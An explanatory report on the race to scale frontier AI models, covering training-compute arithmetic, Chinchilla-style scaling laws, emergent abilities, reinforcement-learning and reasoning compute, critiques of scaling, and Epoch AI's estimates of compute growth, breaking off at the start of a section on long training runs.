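# The race to scale frontier AI models, and what it does to safety

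## What does it mean to scale an AI model, and who is racing?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build these models. Since about 2020 they have competed by training new models with far more computing power than the old ones, and by 2026 the leading companies were releasing new versions every few weeks or months. Some researchers, and some people inside the companies, think this race leaves too little time to find out whether the models are safe. That worry rests on claims about business, technology and safety work, any of which could be wrong on its own.

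### Parameters, data and training

Most frontier models are large language models. A large language model is a very big mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens.

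The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the function. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

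Pretraining sets most of the parameters' values. The training program feeds the model a passage from a huge body of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text.

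Pretraining alone does not make a model a useful assistant. Given a question, the model may well continue with more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. In post-training, developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. In its November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI describes these techniques as ways to draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, but acknowledges that this is a simplification. Post-training used to be a cheap final step, but by autumn 2025 its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

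### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. A short formula gives a good estimate for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters, the "backward pass", costs about twice as much again, so four more. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in their experiments, and Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, which they trained on 300 billion tokens:

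6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

A machine that performed a million billion operations every second, without a pause, would need about ten years to get through that many.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, though Brown and colleagues put this below 10% of the total for the models they examined. It also holds only if every token passes through every parameter. Kimi K3 and many other recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, so only those active parameters count. Although K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, it therefore does not necessarily need 16 times the compute per token.

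Training compute depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a bigger model does not always mean a bigger training run. Two models that DeepMind built after GPT-3 show the difference. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the parameter and token counts below.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
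| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and took slightly more compute to train, because DeepMind trained it on four times as much text.

Running a finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 in training. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, its use has therefore taken as much compute as its training. For GPT-3, that point is 900 billion tokens. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) puts China's current use of all models combined at more than 500 trillion tokens a day.

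### Loss

Developers usually judge whether pretraining is working by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose the text runs "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of one half, its loss on that word is −ln(½), or about 0.69. With a probability of one quarter the loss would be 1.39, and with complete certainty 0. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used would have a loss of about 10.8. The developer averages these values over a large body of held-out text, which is text kept out of the training data. Some sources call this average the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to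 the power of the loss, so a steady probability of one half gives a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

According to OpenAI's essay, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability on the right token rose from roughly 37% to 40% and then to 45% or more. The gain looks small, given that it separates the first ChatGPT from a model that produces new mathematics, and the essay says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss also depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured all 13 of its models on one fixed dataset from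 its own codebase. Another company's loss on other text would not be comparable.

Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and they call the fitted formulas scaling laws. These laws appeal to companies because, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a developer can estimate the improvement before paying for the training run.

### Four meanings of "scaling"

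People use the word for at least four things, and arguments about the race often slide from one to another.

Scaling an AI model can mean giving it more parameters or training it with more compute, measured in FLOP. Most of the statistics track training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

Scaling can also mean using more compute per answer. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and each of those tokens takes as much compute as any other. An answer that takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about a hundred times the compute of one that takes 500. None of this shows up in the loss. According to OpenAI's essay, chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

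Finally, scaling can mean faster or wider release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold, while requests to all its models rose only 1.4-fold. A developer can widen a release much further by publishing the weights, since anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model. Moonshot had a clear reason to publish the weights of Kimi K3. According to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, it had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were published, other companies could serve the model on their own chips.

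Whether scaling slowed down in 2025 depends on which of these meanings one uses, as OpenAI's releases that year show. GPT-4.5, which appeared in February, was a very large pretrained model and was widely seen as a disappointment. GPT-5 followed in the summer and used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Under strong market pressure to release something better, OpenAI put out a reasoning model instead. It used more compute per answer and came out sooner than a model with a larger pretraining run could have.

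### The developers in late 2026

Three American companies lead: Anthropic with its Claude models, OpenAI with GPT and Google DeepMind with Gemini. Their order changes with the month and the test. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 topped the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. But at the end of that month, Carbon ranked first and Fable 5.2 eighth in users' blind votes, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Meta, SpaceXAI and Amazon are also competing. The best-known Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, release the weights of many of their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the strongest open-weight model on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro,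 93 days behind the best closed models, and the strongest American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. It compares only public releases, so the leading companies' private models may be further ahead.

### Three claims

The argument that the race endangers safety needs three things to be true:

- Competition drives scaling. Developers train with more compute, or release sooner and more widely, than they would if they had no rivals.
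- Compute drives capability. Models get better mainly because more computing power goes into them, and less because of better methods or data.
- Speed erodes the safety margin, which is the gap between what a developer can test, understand and safeguard and what its most capable model can do.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. Companies could race to buy chips and be wrong about what they gain from them. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than had been used for any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers told Transformer that it lacked the better algorithms other companies had paid for. This is a single case, and its explanation is disputed, but it shows how companies could keep competing on size while most of the gains came from something else.

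Compute could drive capability just as well without a race. A company with no competitors would still have customers who want better models, and the shift of OpenAI's business users towards its frontier models suggests that this demand is strong. Showing that competition matters therefore requires showing that developers scale more than they would to meet this demand alone. GPT-5 complicates the question, because market pressure seems to have brought its release forward and made its pretraining run smaller, so competition may drive one kind of scaling at the expense of another.

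The claim about safety doesn't depend on the claims about competition and compute. If capabilities doubled every few months through better methods alone, in a single company with no rivals, its testers would be just as short of time, and a limit on training compute would do little to help them. The claim could also be false even if competition and compute both work as the argument supposes, because safety work might speed up too, for instance if capable models take over much of the testing. In its essay, OpenAI expects AI to contribute significantly to monitoring and to alignment (the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend), but judges that this progress will probably be too slow to allow pretraining to advance as fast as it otherwise could. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, but it carries some weight because OpenAI knows its own models well and the conclusion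 goes against its commercial interest.

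## Why does more computing power make a model better?

The claim that compute drives capability began with the scaling laws, which describe how loss falls smoothly as compute grows. They don't establish that a lower loss makes a model more useful, or that a bigger model is the best way to lower it, and critics have questioned both claims.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who trains models, explains the curve by comparing a model to a telescope. A model first learns the patterns that appear constantly in its training data, then rarer and more intricate ones. More parameters act like a wider aperture and more text like a longer exposure, and either one resolves finer detail. If the data were too simple, the model would learn all of it and more compute would not improve it, but ordinary text seems to contain learnable patterns at every level of rarity.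 The post acknowledges that much of this is a practitioner's intuition, without much theory behind it.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The losses followed power laws, so multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction. The exponent for compute was −0.050, which means ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

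The laws also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG differed in size by up to a factor of three, but all were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways: training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, finding the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine compute budgets, and fitting one formula to all the runs. All three methods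 gave roughly the same result, that size and text should increase in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about three times the parameters and three times the tokens.

The disagreement came largely from the training schedule. A training program makes big adjustments to the parameters at first and smaller ones towards the end, on a preset schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models. To see how a model did with less text, they took its loss partway through, when the adjustments were still large and the loss was higher than a shorter run with its own complete schedule would have reached. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this helped to make adding parameters look more effective than adding text. The 2020 models were also much smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best split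 between parameters and text shifts slightly with scale. The two teams also counted parameters differently, as the 2020 paper left out those that store the vocabulary, which make up a larger share of a small model.

DeepMind tested its answer by training two models with a budget of 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, about the size the 2020 recipe recommended, and the other had 2.80 billion, about the size DeepMind's own recipe recommended. The smaller model did better. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection. DeepMind acknowledged that this was only one pair of models at large scale, but it had predicted the result.

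### From the formula to a tenfold increase

The formula that DeepMind fitted gives the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain of the next word a person will write. The N term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the D term is the loss added by training on too little text. Together they make up the reducible loss, the only part that compute can remove. E's value of 1.69 applies only to DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books and other text, so OpenAI's much lower losses on its own code, which is more predictable, do not contradict it.

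A developer with a budget C wants the lowest L. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). A larger model shrinks the first penalty and enlarges the second, and the best choice is the point where a small change in N makes no difference to the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At the best split, then, the two penalties stay in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. Combining this with C ≈ 6ND shows how N and D should grow:

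N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With the fitted values the exponents are about 0.46 and 0.54, close to an even split. Putting these back into either penalty gives the same power of C, so

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^−0.154

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30% (a factor of 10^−0.154, or 0.70). At roughly Gopher's budget, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.24 and a total loss of 1.93. A tenfold increase in compute lowers these to 0.17 and 1.86. The total falls by less than 4% because most of it is irreducible. Each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

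The numbers in the 2022 formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, then refitted the formula. One sign of a problem was a margin of error so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind had rounded the published exponents so much that the formula fit the data poorly. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the cause.

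| | 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.35 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.37 |
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The correction removed an inconsistency in DeepMind's results. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its first two methods, but its formula gave about 70. The advice to use about 20 still holds, but extending the curve far beyond the data is risky. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the 2022 fit predicts a loss of about 1.77, which is lower than the corrected fit allows at any budget.

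Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a feature of the 2020 law, in which the shortages of parameters and text interact rather than simply add up. On one large collection of training runs, the new formula cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds. For the most distant predictions, it reduced the error only from 2.46 to 2.32 when both formulas were fitted to all the runs, but from 9.8 to 1.6 when they were fitted to a subset. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a more general problem, the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different fits can match the same data about equally well.

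### Small models, extra text

The Chinchilla recipe for splitting computing power between model size and training data minimises the cost of training but does not account for the cost of use. A company that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer than the recipe advises, because each answer will then be cheaper to produce.

According to the corrected formula, a developer would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half its size, with 35 billion parameters. That is about 2.6 times as many tokens as Chinchilla was trained on. Training would take 30% more compute, but the smaller model would then need half as much compute to process each token in use. It would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens after training. All the models in China together now process that many in seven or eight minutes.

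Training a smaller model on more text to make up for its size soon stops working as the model shrinks. A model with a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters would need about five times the training compute to match it. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, a model couldn't match Chinchilla with any amount of text, because the loss from its small size alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire reducible loss. These estimates assume text of the same quality and the same training method.

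By 2024, *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter sceptical of grand claims about AI, was reporting that models were getting smaller while their developers trained them for longer.

### Why abilities can appear suddenly

People buy models for their useful abilities, which track loss much less regularly than loss tracks computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected tasks on which models scored near chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. It called such abilities emergent, meaning that only larger models have them.

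Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered that the suddenness comes from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is right in every part. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the argument to a curve of the form xⁿ, which stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up even if x rises steadily. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others:

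| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

A researcher who tested only the first and last of these models would report a new ability, even though the loss improved steadily from model to model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that most of BIG-bench's scoring methods show no emergence, and they produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by their choice of experimental design.

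However, the jumps do not always disappear under scores that give partial credit. The 2022 paper had already reported jumps on three tasks under such scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points to other jumps that persist, including in modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

Smooth scores can also mislead. Some researchers measure the probability a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that this probability can rise without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. It makes a similar argument about the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. If questions have four options, each equally likely to be right,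 a model that always puts full confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

That paper proposes plotting abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. It found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even when they are measured with continuous scores. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the paper's definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. It also reports the view of Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

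The mirage argument probably explains many of the jumps, but it matters less in practice than it might seem to. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure usefulness, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The smooth progress underneath helps forecasters only if someone has found the right quantity to track before the jump. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) similarly distinguishes the testable claim that error falls as a power of compute from the claim that new abilities will emerge, which can't be tested as long as nobody specifies which abilities or when.

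### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

The power laws describe pretraining. Companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning before anyone had published a comparable law for it. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute to train its reasoning model o3 as it did for the earlier o1.

The largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), they trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. The share of correct attempts, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

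R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. (This A and B are unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula.) With B = 2, close to what the team measured for its best method, a model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Further training then adds almost nothing. Pretraining does not level off this sharply, because each tenfold increase in compute still removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss.

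The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000, an extrapolation by a factor of two. The results followed the prediction closely. DeepMind extrapolated by a factor of nearly 200, from experiments of at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to Chinchilla, so reinforcement learning is not yet as predictable. The evidence also comes mostly from one subject, and from problems similar to those in training.

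Training choices can change the ceiling. In an early version of the method, doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, but slowed early progress. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how fast the model reached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better on small compute budgets had lower ceilings and did worse on large ones, so a developer who picks a method from small experiments may pick the wrong one unless they fit the whole curve.

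Model size mattered a great deal. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This is good evidence that pretraining and reinforcement learning complement each other, so a developer that stops enlarging its models may reach the limits of reinforcement learning sooner.

### Longer reasoning

A finished model can also give better answers when it uses more compute. Writing out intermediate steps lets it break up a problem, notice mistakes and try another approach. Developers can also run many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, 20 independent attempts will include a correct answer 88% of the time, and checking the answers can identify it. More attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem, and they help much less if the answers can't be checked.

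Letting a model think for longer can produce large gains. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on poker programs, said in 2024 that letting a program think for 20 seconds about a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is an unusually favourable case, but OpenAI's o1 showed a similar pattern on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute per answer. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* pointed out that this means each equal gain in accuracy requires a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. OpenAI's chart of the results omitted the actual amounts of compute.

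Companies have been willing to use much more compute for reasoning. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, but developers have been quickly increasing how long a model can reason before that happens. The user pays for this reasoning with every answer, whereas the developer pays for pretraining once.

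### The case against "bigger is better"

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) is the fullest criticism of scaling. It accepts that scale is useful in some cases, but disputes the field's views that scale is the main cause of progress and that useful work requires it.

The paper's charts for six kinds of task, from outlining organs in medical scans to understanding text, show diminishing returns, with scores leveling off as models grow. Language models of the same size differ from one another as much as models of different sizes do. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,527 papers by Thompson and colleagues, who estimated that getting the error on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, down to 5% would take another 567 times the compute.

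Defenders of scaling can accept most of this arithmetic, since it is part of the scaling laws, but they disagree about what the returns are worth. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* observes that GPT-3 not only improved on a technical measure but also wrote visibly better than its predecessor and showed a grasp of new concepts. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a well-known essay on GPT-3, recalls that many people had expected the huge increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, which did not happen. Performance on a narrow task, such as finding organs in a scan, may plateau because there is little detail left to learn. If so, the plateau is a poor guide to models trained on all kinds of human writing.

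In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long been a leading advocate of scaling, made a stronger version of this argument when he told Reuters that the results of bigger pretraining runs had plateaued. Obsolete noted that his new company had far less money than its rivals and stood to gain if people believed him. AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that it was too early to declare model scaling dead. A year later, the publication Transformer attributed the plateau to a temporary shortage of chips and to the cheaper gains available from reasoning training. OpenAI's pretraining loss has continued to fall since then, which supports those who defended scaling.

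Varoquaux and colleagues argue more convincingly that many useful applications never needed scale. Researchers predicting the outcome of epileptic seizures found no difference in accuracy between deep learning and logistic regression, a statistical method that runs on any laptop. For tables of business data, methods built on decision trees beat neural networks and train faster. A robot that could serve dishes relied on an image model with 11 million parameters. These examples don't contradict the scaling laws, which concern how well a model predicts broad text. They do count against using a frontier model for everything, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) draws on them to advise researchers to compare every large model with simpler baselines and report its compute and energy use.

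In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has questioned for years whether bigger models are better, argues that small language models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), Hooker finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She credits methods that add little training compute, such as training on instructions, retrieving documents at the time of use, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Hooker has a commercial stake in the question, as Fortune (2026) describes her start-up, Adaption Labs, as a bet against ever-larger models.

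A small recent model may have trained on far more text than a large old one, which partly answers Hooker. But extra text cannot explain everything, because a model with 8 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla under the corrected formula. Something that the formula holds fixed must also have improved. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes much of this improvement to data. A model that trains on raw web pages has to learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns serious mathematics. If a developer selects mathematics, code and science instead, a much smaller model can learn the abilities that people test. The post adds, a little cynically, that this selection also makes the training data more like the tests.

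Hooker is right that size is a bad proxy for ability across different years and methods, but her examples do not show that compute has stopped helping. Showing that would require comparing small and large models trained with the same data and methods. In such comparisons, including DeepMind's and Khatri and colleagues', more compute or a larger model still gives better results. Distillation also requires a larger model for the smaller one to learn from.

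The next objection is cost. Varoquaux and colleagues calculate that the number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months, while the price of computer memory had hardly changed in a decade, so progress depended on spending ever more money. They also estimate that within a few weeks of a chatbot's release, answering questions has consumed more energy than training did. Greater efficiency may not help, because cheaper answers lead people to ask for more of them. Overtrained small models cut the cost of each answer, and many business customers evidently find frontier models worth their price. Neither point answers the environmental objection, since the buyer doesn't pay for the environmental damage.

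Their last objection is that scale concentrates power. Few universities can afford large training runs, and even OpenAI and Anthropic depended on computing power leased from a few larger companies. Three cloud providers supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and much of the money from such investments returns to them as payment for computing. A few firms therefore decide what AI researchers study and which uses are acceptable. Defenders have no good rebuttal to these facts, though they can point to open-weight models.

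Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT think diminishing returns will eventually undo the concentration. Their paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, summarised by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), models what happens as the leading developers approach the floor of the loss curve. In one simulation, reported by MIT Sloan, a developer that increases its compute budget 3.6-fold every year competes with one that spends $1,000 on a model. The first developer's lead grows for about five years and then shrinks steadily.

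This forecast is weakest where it infers ability from loss. Two models can converge in loss while one can do things the other can't, and small falls in loss have made OpenAI's models much more capable. The strongest open-weight models are not low-compute models either, since they come from companies that train models with trillions of parameters.

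## How fast is the scale growing, and what limits it?

Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much compute, depending on which fit of the Chinchilla formula one uses. That increase takes about two and a half years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and about six if it only doubles each year. Further gains from pretraining therefore depend heavily on how long the rapid growth in compute lasts.

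Most published figures on that growth come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. The table gives Epoch's estimates, with 90% ranges where available.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Slower by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | since 2020 | Uncertain, as few recent figures are public |
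| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× (1.3× to 1.5×) | since 2020 | Uncertain, but near its likely limit |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Yes, down from about 6× in 2023 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 | No |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | since 2023 | No |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | to 2026 | No |
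| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025, with similar plans for 2026 | No |

The slowdown in chip sales followed an unusual year, 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

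Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6. Growth over short periods is much harder to measure. For February 2022 to May 2024 alone, the range was 1.5 to 11.8.

It is hard to tell whether training compute has kept growing since 2025. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another year of fivefold growth would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either the largest runs stopped growing for a while, as the smaller pretraining run for GPT-5 suggests, or companies did bigger runs without disclosing them.

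A single total also doesn't show changes in what the compute is used for. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last, because a training stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining's compute and grows this fast overtakes pretraining in about half a year and can then grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips allows.

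### Estimating what developers don't disclose

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, anyone can multiply them by six. When it publishes only its hardware, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a different formula:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI wrote that training its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. If utilisation was 30%, training took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

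For many frontier models, outsiders know neither the training hardware nor the amount of data. Epoch AI can still estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the point where the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. This works only if the developer's methods are about as efficient as those behind the known models. If they are more efficient, the estimate is too high. Because the estimates assume that compute drives capability, they can't be used as evidence for that claim, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from analyses that test it.

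Epoch AI expects 90% of the estimates it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. For a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP, the 90% range is about 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁷. A 31-fold error equals more than two years of growth at the fivefold annual rate.

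Errors in both directions in training compute estimates mostly cancel out in a trend across dozens of models, but an error shared by all the recent closed models would skew the trend. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

### More chips, longer runs, better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI measured each of these for the largest training runs since 2018:

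| Source of growth | Growth per year (10th to 90th percentile) | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× (1.50× to 1.91×) | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (1.37× to 1.71×) | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× (1.36× to 1.48×) | about 27% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the three factors multiply. Together they give growth of 3.6 times a year. This is a little less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly over the same period, because Epoch AI lacks some of the figures for many models. Among the five largest models at any time, the number of chips accounts for nearly half the growth.

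Better chips also keep the cost of training from rising as fast as the compute. The cost grows about 3.5 times a year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together imply that compute grows about 5.2 times a year (3.5 × 1.49).

### Why very long runs may not pay

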